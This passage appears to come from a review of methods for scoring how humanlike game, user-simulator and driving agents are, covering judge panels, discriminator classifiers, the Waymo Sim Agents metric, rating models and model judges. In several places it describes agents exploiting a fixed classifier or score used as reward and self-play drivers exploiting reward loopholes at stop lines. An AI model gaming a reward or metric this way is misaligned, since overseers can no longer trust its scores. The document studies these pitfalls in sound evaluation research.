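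The direct comparisons at least agree on the order of the two agents, but the comparisons with people suggest the opposite order. Judges picked the person over the hybrid agent 84% of the time and over the symbolic agent 77% of the time, so the symbolic agent was harder to tell from a person. This gap doesn't establish the opposite order, because it is barely significant and the two studies used different judges and clips. But it further weakens the claim that Colbert and Saeedi's score agrees with human judgment, since the score matches only one of the two orders.

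In a follow-up, *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) found no difference between the two agents. They recruited 50 new judges for each, and the median judge picked the person in five of six pairs in both cases. They also built a third agent that had finer control over turning and was penalised for sudden camera movements, collisions and slow progress. With this agent, the median of 92 judges was right in three of six pairs, as expected by chance.

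The third agent passed the test because the 95% interval for the judges' median accuracy included 50%. A smaller panel would make the test easier to pass, because it treats a lack of evidence as a pass. The panel was fairly large, and the result held when the researchers repeatedly cut it to 50 judges. A more important limit is that all the judges saw the same six pairs of clips.

The judges also differed in how they understood the question. Milani and colleagues asked in which clip the character moved more like a human would in the real world. In a sample of 53 written explanations, only two were clearly about real-world movement, 11 were clearly about how people play video games, and the rest were ambiguous. One judge objected that a jump in one clip would badly hurt a real person. Another thought that bumping into a wall looked human because distracted players do it. The less accurate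 judges more often cited smooth movement as a sign of a machine, while the more accurate ones more often cited it as a sign of a person.

Similar disagreement appears outside games. *DIAL* (2025) asked experienced annotators to tell real conversations from those of four simulators, then ranked the simulators separately for each annotator by how often that annotator mistook them for people. Agreement between these rankings was 0.39, where 1 means that all annotators produce the same order.

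The information a classifier is given limits how closely it can agree with judges. If 62% of judges' choices favour the hybrid agent, a classifier that is given only the agents' identities does best by always picking the hybrid, which matches a randomly selected judge's choice 62% of the time.

### Differences that no person would notice

A classifier can combine many differences that are each too small to see. Suppose people turn left at 50% of junctions and an agent at 45%, independently each time. The best possible classifier is right 52.5% of the time from one turn, about 69% from 100 turns, and about 94% from 1,000. Someone watching would have to count hundreds of turns to notice the difference.

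*Modeling Fly Social Behavior with Agent-Centric Pose Forecasting* (2026) trained classifiers to tell recorded flies from simulated ones. Over the first 64 frames, a classifier given only position and posture was as little as 65% accurate, while one given speeds was much more accurate. The paper attributes this to subtle differences in movement that aren't obvious to an expert. In another test, the first four simulated frames were enough for 92% accuracy. As a control, a classifier trained to separate two halves of the real data performed at chance.

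The same control is useful for human episodes, but a second version should test whether a classifier can tell one person from the others. If it can pick out an ordinary player with 80% accuracy, then picking out the agent with the same accuracy isn't strong evidence that the agent behaves unlike a human.

Some differences between human and agent recordings are unrelated to behaviour. In the Navigation Turing Test, people had to stop each recording by hand, so their clips ended with a few seconds of standing still. The researchers cut these seconds before showing the clips to judges. A classifier trained on the uncut recordings could have identified the people by that pause alone.

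*SimEval-IR* (2026), a toolkit for comparing real and simulated search-engine sessions, makes checks for such clues mandatory. One check trains a classifier only on metadata, such as timestamp conventions and missing fields, and another shuffles the labels. Both should score near chance, which the toolkit defines as an AUC below 0.55. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random real session a higher score than a random simulated one. If either check fails, the toolkit drops the realism score from its report. A further check removes session length to show how much the main result depends on it.

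Even without such clues, a strong classifier may distinguish every agent from humans. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 user simulators. A simple linear classifier told each one from real users with 90.9% to 99.6% accuracy, so a pass-or-fail test would reject them all. But the accuracies correlated strongly with the paper's measures of distance, so they still helped show which simulators were closer to real users.

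### One classifier for all agents, or one for each

A developer can train a classifier once and use it to score every later agent, which saves work but is risky. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) uses a fixed classifier trained to tell people from one baseline simulator, and warns that its score measures resemblance relative to that baseline's particular flaws and is not a calibrated measure of human-likeness. A new agent without those flaws can score well even if it has other obvious ones. In the parcel town, a classifier trained on agents that bump into walls might give a high score to one that glides along the middle of the road.

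The alternative is to train a new classifier for each agent, as *DIAL* does for its simulators, using 1,600 sessions for training and 400 for testing each time. Each classifier's accuracy then measures how easy that agent is to tell from people. Comparing agents this way is fair only if the classifiers have the same design, amount of data and human episodes. This approach also requires many rollouts, which take computing time but no human judgment.

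Larger logs and better classifiers make it easier to tell whether a person or an agent was playing, but don't by themselves make the score a better guide to how people perceive the agent. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, trained a classifier on 93,195 game logs from a turn-based tactical game. It combined maps of the battlefield with running totals such as damage dealt, and reached an F1 score of 0.92, averaged over people and bots, compared with 0.58 for an earlier model. F1 combines the share of a class that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that class.

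Fewer than 4% of the matches involved a person, and the classifier's results for people were weaker than its average. It found 81% of the human cases, and 87% of the cases it labelled human were human. The earlier model had trained on only 800 matches, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. The paper describes cross-validation over the game logs but doesn't mention separating them by player, and it doesn't compare the classifier's scores with human judgments.

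Świechowski and Ślęzak suggest improving bots until they fool the classifier, then retraining it on the new bots. Retraining matters because, as Devlin and colleagues warn, an agent rewarded with a fixed classifier's score can learn to exploit the classifier instead of behaving more like people. They advise against using their own classifiers as a reward. Each retraining also changes the scale, so a developer has to rescore the old rollouts with the new classifier to show progress between versions.

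## Scoring simulated drivers against recorded traffic

The comparisons so far apply when the log holds several human episodes of the same task. Traffic logs rarely do, because each situation on the road arises once, with one set of drivers. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition from the self-driving car company Waymo, scores agents against a single recording of each scene. Its data and scoring formula are public, so outside researchers have examined the score closely, and some have trained agents to maximise it.

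Waymo tests its driving software in simulation, which needs other traffic around the tested car. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain why two simple kinds of traffic work badly. Cars that replay a recording keep to their path even when the tested car is now in the way, so they seem more aggressive than real drivers. Cars that follow hand-written rules give way too readily. Montali and colleagues therefore call an agent realistic if it matches the full distribution of human behaviour.

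### One recording and 32 rollouts

Each scene lasts about nine seconds and gives the position and heading of the surrounding vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians ten times a second. Entrants receive a map and the first second of the scene, then simulate the remaining eight seconds in closed loop for up to 128 road users, including Waymo's own car. Waymo does not release the real futures of the test scenes, which number about 44,500.

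A recording shows only one of the things a driver might have done. An agent can drive the same scene as often as the evaluator likes, so entrants submit 32 rollouts per scene. The score then depends on how probable the recorded behaviour is, judging by those rollouts. This is the idea behind log loss, applied to features of the driving instead of single actions:

1. For each road user, compute a feature, such as speed, at all 80 time steps of all 32 rollouts.
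2. Sort these 2,560 values into a histogram, adding a small constant to every bin so that none is empty.
3. For each time step of the recording, look up the share of the bin that the recorded value falls in.
4. Average the logarithms of these shares, then take the exponential to turn the result back into a probability.

Suppose the histogram has only two bins, slow and fast. The recorded car was slow for two seconds and then fast for six. In the agent's rollouts, 40% of the speeds are slow and 60% are fast. The agent's score for speed is

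$$\exp(0.25 \ln 0.40 + 0.75 \ln 0.60) = 0.54.$$

An exact copy of the recording would score $\exp(0.25 \ln 0.25 + 0.75 \ln 0.75) = 0.57$. An agent that drove fast for six seconds and then slowly for two would also score 0.57, because the histogram doesn't record the order. Montali and colleagues chose this method so that agents wouldn't have to do everything at the same moment as the recorded driver.

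A yes-or-no event such as a collision has one value per rollout. Its score is the share of rollouts that agree with the recording, apart from the small constant.

An exact copy of a recording scores less than 1 whenever the recorded car's speed varies, so the highest possible score differs from scene to scene. Over the whole 2023 test set, 32 copies of each recording scored 0.765, which Montali and colleagues treat as a practical upper bound. Even that target is too strict, because a simulator that matched human drivers perfectly couldn't reliably predict whether a particular driver was about to turn left. Nobody knows how far below 0.765 it would score, because no second group of people drove the same scenes to provide a human-to-human baseline.

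### The measures and their weights

The total score in the 2023 version was a weighted average of nine measures covering motion, interaction with other road users, and position on the map. Montali and colleagues set the weights by hand and, to promote safety, gave double weight to collisions and leaving the road. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the weights for 2025, when these two measures made up half of the total.

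| Measure | Weight, 2023 | Weight, 2025 | Score of a copied recording, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.561 |
| Acceleration | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.329 |
| Turning speed | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.563 |
| Turning acceleration | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.489 |
| Distance to nearest road user | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.971 |
| Collision | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.999 |
| Time to collision | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.881 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.712 |
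| Leaving the road | 0.18 | 0.25 | 1.000 |
| Running a red light | – | 0.05 | – |

For 2023, the paper gives only the two-to-one ratio. The values 0.09 and 0.18 reproduce its published totals.

Waymo has also changed how it computes the measures. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)*, the page for the original leaderboard, an update in December 2023 made the collision and off-road checks more accurate. The 2024 edition of Waymo's *Sim Agents* lists four more changes:

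- smoother estimates of speed and acceleration
- rounded capsules instead of boxes for detecting collisions
- better off-road detection around overpasses
- recalibrated histogram bins

The 2025 edition of Waymo's *Sim Agents* added the red-light measure and restricted time to collision to vehicles.

These changes make scores from different years incomparable. In 2023, a constant-velocity baseline, which keeps every road user at its last speed and heading, scored 0.238. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports 0.399 for a constant-velocity baseline on the 2025 version. The increase presumably comes from the changes rather than from more humanlike driving.

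### When certainty beats matching

Montali and colleagues' formula turns the logarithms back into probabilities in step 4, then averages over scenes. With this order, an agent can score higher by not matching people.

Suppose that 70% of drivers in a certain position leave the mapped road to reach a car park. An agent that does the same in 70% of its rollouts scores 0.70 if the recorded driver left the road and 0.30 if not. Its average is

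$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58.$$

An agent that leaves the road every time scores 1 in 70% of scenes and 0 in the rest, so its average is 0.70. Match rate has the same flaw at the fork, where it rewards an agent for always taking the most popular route.

If the formula averaged the logarithms over scenes instead, the agent that matched people would get the better score, with a log loss of 0.61 nats. With the paper's reported constant of 0.1 per bin, the agent that always leaves the road would have a log loss of 1.73 nats, because it gives almost no probability to what 30% of drivers do.

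How much this matters depends on how the code combines the road users within a scene, which the formula doesn't specify. Suppose a scene has ten such drivers, each deciding independently. If the code averages their probabilities, certainty still scores 0.70 and matching 0.58. If it averages their logarithms and then takes the exponential, certainty scores about 0.24 and matching 0.55, because a few wrong predictions pull down the score for the whole scene. Code meant to reward matching should therefore take the exponential only as the last step.

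The 2023 results show that varied trajectories can score higher than a single repeated one. Waymo tested a model called Wayformer in two ways, repeating its most probable trajectory 32 times or sampling different trajectories. When the model replanned twice a second, the repeated trajectory scored 0.425 and the varied ones 0.472. Repeating one trajectory is risky on the measures with many bins, because a speed that is slightly off at each step can land in a nearly empty bin every time.

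### The leaderboard

Waymo publishes the standings on its challenge page, and each team can submit up to three times every 30 days. Pei and colleagues collected the leading published methods for the 2025 version when their entry, SMART-R1, took first place. Later entries may have overtaken it. The last column, minADE, is the average distance in metres between the recorded path and the closest of the 32 rollouts. It doesn't count towards the total.

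| Method | Total | Motion | Interaction | Map | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 0.4944 | 0.8110 | 0.9201 | 1.29 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 | 0.4887 | 0.8116 | 0.9207 | 1.32 |
| CLSFT | 0.7846 | 0.4931 | 0.8106 | 0.9177 | 1.31 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7844 | 0.4893 | 0.8128 | 0.9164 | 1.35 |
| comBOT | 0.7837 | 0.4899 | 0.8102 | 0.9175 | 1.37 |
| UniMM | 0.7829 | 0.4914 | 0.8089 | 0.9161 | 1.29 |
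| SimFormer | 0.7820 | 0.4920 | 0.8060 | 0.9167 | 1.32 |
| SMART (rerun by Pei and colleagues) | 0.7814 | 0.4854 | 0.8089 | 0.9153 | 1.39 |

Only 0.0044 separates first place from last. The order also depends on the weights. TrajTok scores higher than SMART-R1 on interaction and map position but lower on motion, which counts for 20% of the total. If motion counted for 10%, the two would be nearly tied.

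The scores of weaker methods are further apart. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* reports 0.7145 for its own model, which lets a user adjust the simulated drivers' behaviour, and 0.6988 for the earlier TrafficBots V1.5. On the 2024 version, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, a traffic simulator that isn't trained on recordings.

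### Labelling errors and the error-free driver

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested the score on artificial drivers. The first test used recorded scenes with no collisions or off-road events. Exact copies of the recordings scored 0.820 and a random policy scored 0.454. The usable range therefore covers less than half of the scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.6 is closer to random driving than to the recordings.

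Cornelisse then added false collisions to the exact copies. Adding one collision to each of the 32 rollouts lowered the total score from 0.82 to 0.57, which matches the 25% weight on collisions. Adding collisions at many time steps of a single rollout barely changed the total, because the measure registers only whether a rollout contains a collision, not how many.

In 5,000 randomly chosen training scenes, Cornelisse found an apparent collision in 4.2% of recorded trajectories and an off-road event in 16.3%. The recordings show ordinary driving, so the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, such as a box drawn slightly too large around a parked car. Cornelisse counts the off-road events as errors too, though some could be real, such as a driver pulling into a driveway that isn't on the map.

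*Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes one such scene. Noise in the recording makes a human-driven car appear to drive into the road boundary, so an agent trained with reinforcement learning to avoid the boundary scores far lower than a less careful one. The paper's manual review found cases like this in about 6% of validation scenes.

To measure the combined effect, Cornelisse built an error-free driver that copies every recorded trajectory exactly, except that its collision and off-road indicators are always set to "no". It scored 0.72 on the 5,000 training scenes, which would have ranked it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard at the time. The comparison is rough because the leaderboard uses different scenes. It also favors the error-free driver, which has access to the recorded driver's future trajectory.

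The score of 0.72 is lower than expected from the error rates alone. If the code averages probabilities over road users, missing a collision in 4.2% of trajectories and an off-road event in 16.3% should lower the score by $0.25 \times 0.042 + 0.25 \times 0.163$, or about 0.05. If copies score about 0.82 on these scenes as well, the error-free driver scored about 0.10 lower, twice the expected drop. Averaging logarithms within each scene could explain the difference, because one mislabelled car would lower the score for all the cars around it.

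Cornelisse is only partly right that the score has no clear upper bound. The bound varies with the scenes, and dividing by the score of the copied recordings, as Cornelisse suggests, would make totals easier to read. But Cornelisse's concern that the score might not stay between 0 and 1 doesn't apply with the normalised histograms that Montali and colleagues describe, because every measure is then a probability and the total can't exceed 1.

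### What the simulated drivers are for

Waymo describes the challenge as matching a distribution. Cornelisse acknowledges this in a footnote but is mainly interested in evaluating a policy that will drive a real car. Human mistakes need to be treated differently for these two purposes.

Estimating how often new driving software will crash in ordinary traffic requires simulated drivers who make mistakes as often as people do. If they are too careful, they will brake in time to prevent crashes the software would otherwise cause, and the estimate will be too low. Montali and colleagues make this point about 2023 entries that searched for collision-free futures. Real drivers are sometimes distracted, and removing their collisions cuts off the tail of the distribution. For this use, Waymo's aim is the right one, and a simulated driver that never makes mistakes should score lower.

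Cornelisse is right that giving a policy a low score for avoiding crashes is perverse if the policy will control a car. The same applies to some simulations. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* that unintended collisions by simulated drivers distort experimental results. For example, a developer testing how a car handles a sudden lane change doesn't want an unrelated car to hit it from behind.

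Reproducing labelling errors helps neither use, since simulated drivers don't need to copy a badly drawn box for a car to be tested. The challenge also provides little evidence about real crashes because the dataset contains few of them, as Montali and colleagues acknowledge.

The score also doesn't necessarily reward an agent for matching the human error rate. Suppose 4.2% of recordings contain a collision and nothing in the scene predicts which ones. If the code averages probabilities, an agent that collides in 4.2% of its rollouts scores 0.920 on collisions, and one that never collides scores 0.958. An agent would score best by colliding in exactly the scenes where the recording does, which mostly means predicting where the labels are wrong.

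Another limit is that a less responsive version of a model can score higher, even though Waymo wanted simulated drivers for their ability to react. Wayformer with varied trajectories scored 0.472 when it replanned twice a second, ignoring new observations for half a second at a time, and 0.365 when it replanned ten times a second. Montali and colleagues found that methods trained only on recorded situations needed slower replanning to score well. The scores also don't test whether either version would react sensibly to an unfamiliar car, because the recording shows only what happened around the car that was there.

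### Drivers that learn without human examples

Self-play trains simulated drivers without imitating human ones. Copies of an agent share the road, and each is rewarded for reaching its destination and penalized for crashing or leaving the road. The best-known example is GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in February 2025. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that GIGAFLOW needed nine individually tuned reward terms to make its drivers behave naturally. An agent rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

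PufferDrive, an open-source driving simulator, includes its own version of Waymo's score. PufferDrive's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark* gives results for 229 scenes without labelling errors. This version gives its agents the recorded driver's destination, so its scores aren't comparable with those on Waymo's leaderboard.

| | Total | Motion | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
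| Copied recordings | 0.832 | 0.606 | 0.846 | 0.961 |
| Imitation (CLSFT) | 0.805 | 0.534 | 0.830 | 0.949 |
| Self-play | 0.737 | 0.319 | 0.789 | 0.938 |
| Random policy | 0.485 | 0.214 | 0.657 | 0.408 |

On a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the copied recordings score 1, imitation scores 0.92 and self-play 0.73. Nearly two-thirds of self-play's shortfall comes from motion, even though motion has a small weight. The self-play agent stays on the road and keeps its distance almost as people do, but its speed and steering are much less human. On motion alone, it scores closer to the random policy than to the copied recordings.

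Some researchers keep self-play and add a human reference policy, a model trained on recordings to predict how people would drive. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) rewards the agent for actions that are likely under the reference policy. It also penalises the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the reference policy at every step. The table shows its results on Waymo's validation scenes. Only the vehicles were simulated, while pedestrians and cyclists followed their recordings.

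| | Total | Motion | Interaction | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.710 | 0.327 | 0.751 | 12.7 |
| Self-play with a small human dataset | 0.716 | 0.341 | 0.756 | 12.3 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.411 | 0.779 | 4.1 |
| Imitation (SMART) | 0.720 | 0.450 | 0.725 | 1.8 |
| Imitation (CAT-K) | 0.766 | 0.490 | 0.792 | 1.5 |

SPACeR closes about half of the gap between plain self-play and CAT-K, the imitation model it uses as its reference policy, and simulates more than nine times as many scenes per second. Very different driving can receive similar total scores. Plain self-play comes within 0.01 of SMART, with both near 0.71, but its closest rollout is almost 13 metres from the recorded path on average, compared with under two metres for SMART.

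Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues used far less human data. They fitted a reference policy to 30 minutes of human driving, then trained the agent on the equivalent of about 63 years of simulated driving. Their KL divergence puts the human distribution first, as log loss does, while SPACeR's puts the agent's distribution first.

In a test where all other traffic followed its recorded path, the self-play agent trained with 30 minutes of human data caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes. An agent trained by self-play alone caused one in 2.1%, and an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused one in 1.6%. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues also report that human data made the self-play agents more human-like by Waymo's realism measures.

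Some failures of self-play wouldn't clearly show up in Waymo's score. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested them on two other benchmarks. The agents exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. Waymo's score has no measure for stop signs, and running a red light accounts for only 5% of the total.

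### Training on the score itself

SPACeR learns from a model of human driving and only afterwards gets a score. SMART-R1 uses Waymo's score as its reward. Pei and colleagues started from an imitation model and trained it in three stages:

1. They trained the model on its own rollouts, steering it back towards the recordings.
2. They used reinforcement learning, computing the official score for each rollout. Scores above 0.77 made the agent's choices more likely and scores below 0.77 made them less likely. A penalty kept the agent close to the model from the first stage.
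3. They repeated the first stage to restore some of the human driving that reinforcement learning had displaced.

The reward measures agreement with recordings, using weights that Waymo chose. Pei and colleagues describe training on this reward as aligning the agent with "human preferences and evaluation metrics", although nobody expressed a preference.

On a 2% sample of the validation scenes, the model's score rose only slightly, from 0.7734 after the first stage to 0.7740 after reinforcement learning and 0.7746 after the final stage. Moving the threshold from 0.77 to 0.76 lowered the score by 0.0005, almost as much as reinforcement learning had added. Three standard reinforcement learning methods lowered the score to between 0.7611 and 0.7701. So using the score as a reward didn't automatically raise it, and a lead this small may depend on careful tuning.

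On the test set, SMART-R1 scored 0.0012 higher than the version without reinforcement learning. About three-quarters of that gain came from the collision and off-road measures, the two with the largest weights and known labelling errors. The off-road score, and with it the total, can rise because the agent stays on the road more often where people did, or because it now leaves the road where a faulty recording shows a car doing so.

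The second possibility is plausible. For the error-free driver to score 0.72 while copying everything else, its scores for collisions and leaving the road must total about 1.6 out of 2, whereas SMART-R1's total 1.93. If the test recordings contain similar errors, the leading agents must be reproducing some of them. These errors may be easy to learn to reproduce, because a parked car whose box overlaps the kerb in the first second will probably still overlap it eight seconds later.

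When an agent hasn't been trained on a score, a high score is evidence about more than the features it measures. An agent that gets the speeds, distances and turns right has probably learned to drive somewhat as people do, so its timing and its behaviour at stop signs are likely to be reasonable too. Training on the score weakens that inference, because the agent can improve the measured features directly and the reward doesn't penalize it for getting worse at the rest. For example, it could learn to produce the right mixture of speeds in the wrong order without lowering its score.

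Hidden test scenes don't prevent this. They stop an agent from memorising the recordings, but it can exploit a loophole in the formula just as well on new scenes. Evaluators need at least one measure that wasn't used in training. For SMART-R1, minADE comes closest, and its results are mixed. On the validation sample, it worsened from 1.398 to 1.419 metres between the first and last stages. On the test set, SMART-R1 had a lower minADE than CLSFT, 1.289 against 1.307.

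A better check would cover something the score doesn't measure, such as the order of a driver's actions. Cornelisse suggests measuring how large a gap in traffic a driver accepts and when the driver yields. The recordings already contain many such decisions, so an evaluator could compare them with the agent's without asking anyone for new judgments.

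## Reusing human judgments collected for earlier agents

Traffic recordings show what drivers did, but not what people think of a simulated driver. Developers who have paid people to judge earlier agents would like to reuse those judgments to score the next agent, but this is difficult because the judges never saw it.

The Minecraft archive *BEDD* is partly meant for this kind of reuse. It contains 3,049 paired comparisons from 273 hours of judging. Its 17 players are 13 entries from a 2022 competition, an agent trained by behavioural cloning, a random agent, and two of the researchers, who served as human experts. Milani and colleagues always paired clips that started in the same place in the same Minecraft world. They spent $14,849 on the comparisons, or nearly $5 each.

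### From paired judgments to ratings

Seventeen players make 136 possible pairs, and there are four tasks, so the archive has fewer than six comparisons for the average pair on each task. That is too few to rank two players from their direct comparisons alone. A rating model avoids this problem by giving each player a single number and fitting those numbers to all the comparisons together.

In the Bradley-Terry model, judges prefer player $i$, with rating $r_i$, to player $j$ with probability

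$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

We fit the model by finding the ratings that make the recorded judgments most probable. Suppose judges preferred parcel agent J to agent K in 75% of comparisons, odds of 3 to 1, and K to agent L in 60%, odds of 1.5 to 1. In this model the odds multiply, so judges should prefer J to L at 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. The prediction fails if judges prefer J to K and K to L, but L to J, which could happen if L has a habit that looks good only next to J.

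Milani and colleagues used TrueSkill, a system that tracks an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty in that estimate. Elo, the traditional chess rating, doesn't track uncertainty. In TrueSkill, a win raises the estimate and a loss lowers it, with larger changes when the result is surprising or the uncertainty is high. The researchers also chose which pair of players to show next by how much it would reduce the uncertainty.

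| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Second human expert | 2.43 |
| First human expert | 2.17 |
| GoUp (best competition entry) | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second-best entry) | 0.13 |
| Behavioural cloning | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.35 |

These ratings are based on judgments of which player was better overall. To rank the players by human-likeness, an evaluator would have to fit separate ratings to the answers about which player seemed more human-like, and the ranking could differ.

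### No comparison, no rating

A new agent appears in none of the 3,049 archived comparisons, so a rating of −5 fits them as well as a rating of +5. More comparisons between the old agents wouldn't help. TrueSkill will still display a number for the new agent, but only the default that every player starts with.

A developer can still use the archive to reduce the number of new comparisons they have to buy, or to train a model that predicts the missing judgments.

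To score a new agent, a developer needs only comparisons that include it, and can use the archived clips as opponents if the agent starts in the same worlds. Each archived player took part in about 359 comparisons. Collecting that many for a new agent would take about 32 hours of judging and cost about $1,750, roughly an eighth of the original effort.

Choosing opponents close in strength to the new agent saves more comparisons. If judges prefer the new agent to a well-measured opponent with probability $p$, the standard error of its Bradley-Terry rating after $n$ comparisons is $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. A hundred comparisons with an equal opponent give a standard error of 0.20. Reaching the same precision takes more than 500 comparisons with an opponent that the new agent beats 95% of the time.

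In the Minecraft archive, no player's rating falls between GoUp's 0.73 and the first expert's 2.17. An agent clearly better than those of 2022 could well fall in that gap and have no opponent with a similar rating.

Since panels of judges differ, the new panel should also repeat some of the archived comparisons. If its answers differ systematically from the old ones, the old ratings are a poor scale for the new agent.

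### Predicting the missing judgments

Predicting people's judgments is the only way to avoid collecting new ones. Milani and colleagues suggest training a model on the archived judgments to predict which player people would choose. The usual design keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each player's fixed rating with a score that a network computes from the clip. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which tests such "reward models" for text, describes this as the canonical formulation. The network can score a new agent from the agent's clips alone.

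*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) trained reward models on preferences between a game agent's episodes, then checked how often the models ranked held-out episodes correctly. It notes that the scores' scale is arbitrary because the models learn only from comparisons. For example, adding 10 to every score changes none of the predicted preferences. A developer therefore has to score the archived clips too and compare the new agent's scores with theirs.

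Holding out episodes or pairs at random makes the test too easy. If one archived agent always spins its camera before walking and usually loses, the model can learn to recognise the spin and predict a loss. A plain table of ratings, which doesn't use the clips at all, could also do well on that test. The test should instead hold out whole agents:

1. Remove one player, along with every comparison it took part in, and train on the rest. In the Minecraft archive this leaves about 2,690 comparisons.
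2. Predict the comparisons removed, and count how often the predictions agree with the judges.
3. Use the predictions to place the removed player among the others, and compare this with its real place.
4. Repeat for each of the other players.

A developer who wants to compare two versions of a new agent has to remove two players at a time from the training data, since the model will have seen neither version. This leaves an average of only about 22 archived comparisons to check each pair. The starting worlds need similar care, because Milani and colleagues specify only 11 per task for evaluation, few enough for a model to memorise where the caves are.

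The target is for a model to agree with human judges as often as they agree with each other, which is less than 100% of the time. Even very high agreement doesn't guarantee the right ranking of agents. Suppose people judge 60% of agent J's clips to be human, and 55% of agent K's. A model matches their judgments on all of J's clips, but labels another 10% of K's clips human because K moves its camera smoothly. Its agreement averages 95% across the two agents, but it ranks K first, 65% to 60%.

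A much less accurate model can still rank the agents correctly if it makes the same kinds of error on every agent. For example, a model that misjudges 30% of clips, regardless of which agent made them, would score an agent with a true rate of 60% at 54% and one with a true rate of 40% at 46%, which narrows the gap but keeps the order. The third step therefore matters as much as the second.

Passing the test shows only that the model can handle agents about as unusual as those in the archive. To check whether a new agent qualifies, the evaluator can measure how far its clips are from the nearest archived clips, and do the same for each held-out player. If the new agent is further away than any of them, the agreement figures don't apply to it. Disagreement among several trained models is another warning sign, but models trained on the same archive can all make the same mistake.

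### Why final results still need people

Milani and colleagues want automated evaluation to give quick feedback during development, but require human evaluators for final results. They also warn against optimising simple proxies. In the house-building task, for instance, people right-click about 180 times per episode, mostly to place blocks, but an agent rewarded for right-clicks could easily reach that number without building a house.

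*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that DeepMind's agents in the simulated playhouse did poorly when they were trained on the programmed rewards of six scripted tasks and people judged them on a wider range of scenarios. Agents trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback did better. People scored them significantly higher than agents trained only to imitate, and they also outperformed an imitator with more than twice as many parameters. A learned judge can therefore be a useful reward, but the evidence that the agents had improved came from human scores.

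### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can judge clips without training on the archive. *MCU* (2023), an evaluation framework for Minecraft agents, gives such a model two videos and a list of grading criteria. The model must list its evidence and then choose one of four verdicts, including a tie and "both are bad". A developer can then use the whole archive to check the model's verdicts against human judgments.

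Agreement between model judges and people varies a great deal. In *BrowserArena* (2025), which compares web-browsing agents with each other, GPT-4o agreed with the original human verdicts 68% of the time and o4-mini 58%, with ties allowed. With only 25 tasks, each figure has a standard error of nine or ten percentage points. Both models are now old. GPT-4o reached 79% agreement when it saw only the written record of each agent's actions, but 48% when it saw only the animated screen recordings, even though its stated confidence went up.

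Pictures sometimes help model judges. *AJ-Bench* (2026) gave judges of office-software tasks a text description of the screen, a screenshot, or both. Screenshots alone worked best for Word and the combination worked best for Excel, while for PowerPoint the combination did about as well as text alone. The best input apparently has to be found separately for each kind of task.

The highest agreement comes from a simpler question, whether the agent finished its task. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026) had three people and a vision-language model grade 100 agent episodes as failure, partial success or success. The model matched the majority human grade in 88.3% of cases. Task completion is often visible in the last few screens, whereas human-likeness can depend on the whole episode.

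Two further studies evaluated videos from generative models instead of agents' rollouts. In *AxE* (2026), a model judge agreed with people on 87% of 578 pairs of events. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement, which makes the 87% less impressive. A separate automatic score ranked nine video models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

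*RoboJudge* (2026) found lower agreement between automated judges and people on whether generated robot videos were physically believable. The best existing judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with people's, and models specialised for robotics reached 0.26 at most. The judges often missed objects that changed or interacted inconsistently, or counted a task as completed when the final state was incorrect.

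Fine-tuning on the task raised one general model's correlation on the same question from 0.38 to 0.62. Several judges built for other kinds of video reached 0.20 or less. An archive of ratings for the developer's own task is therefore more useful than a judge built for another field.

These agreement figures are encouraging for automatic judgments of success, but none of them measures agreement on which player seemed more human. A developer who wants a judge of human-likeness still has to test one on held-out agents.

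### How earlier cheap measures compared with live judges

Before vision-language models were good enough to use as judges, researchers relied on cheaper measures. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compared three of these with live evaluation in the simulated playhouse. The last column gives the rank correlation across agents.

| Measure | New human work per agent | Correlation with live evaluation |
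|---|---|---|
| Log probability of recorded human actions | None | 0.46 |
| Success on scripted tasks | None | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | People mark 1,600 clips | 0.81 |

The first measure is log probability, which is log loss with the sign reversed. It gave a "grasp" the same weight as one of the many moments when a player does nothing, although a single grasp can decide whether the task succeeds. Many of the better agents also had nearly the same score, so the measure mainly helped to identify bad ones.

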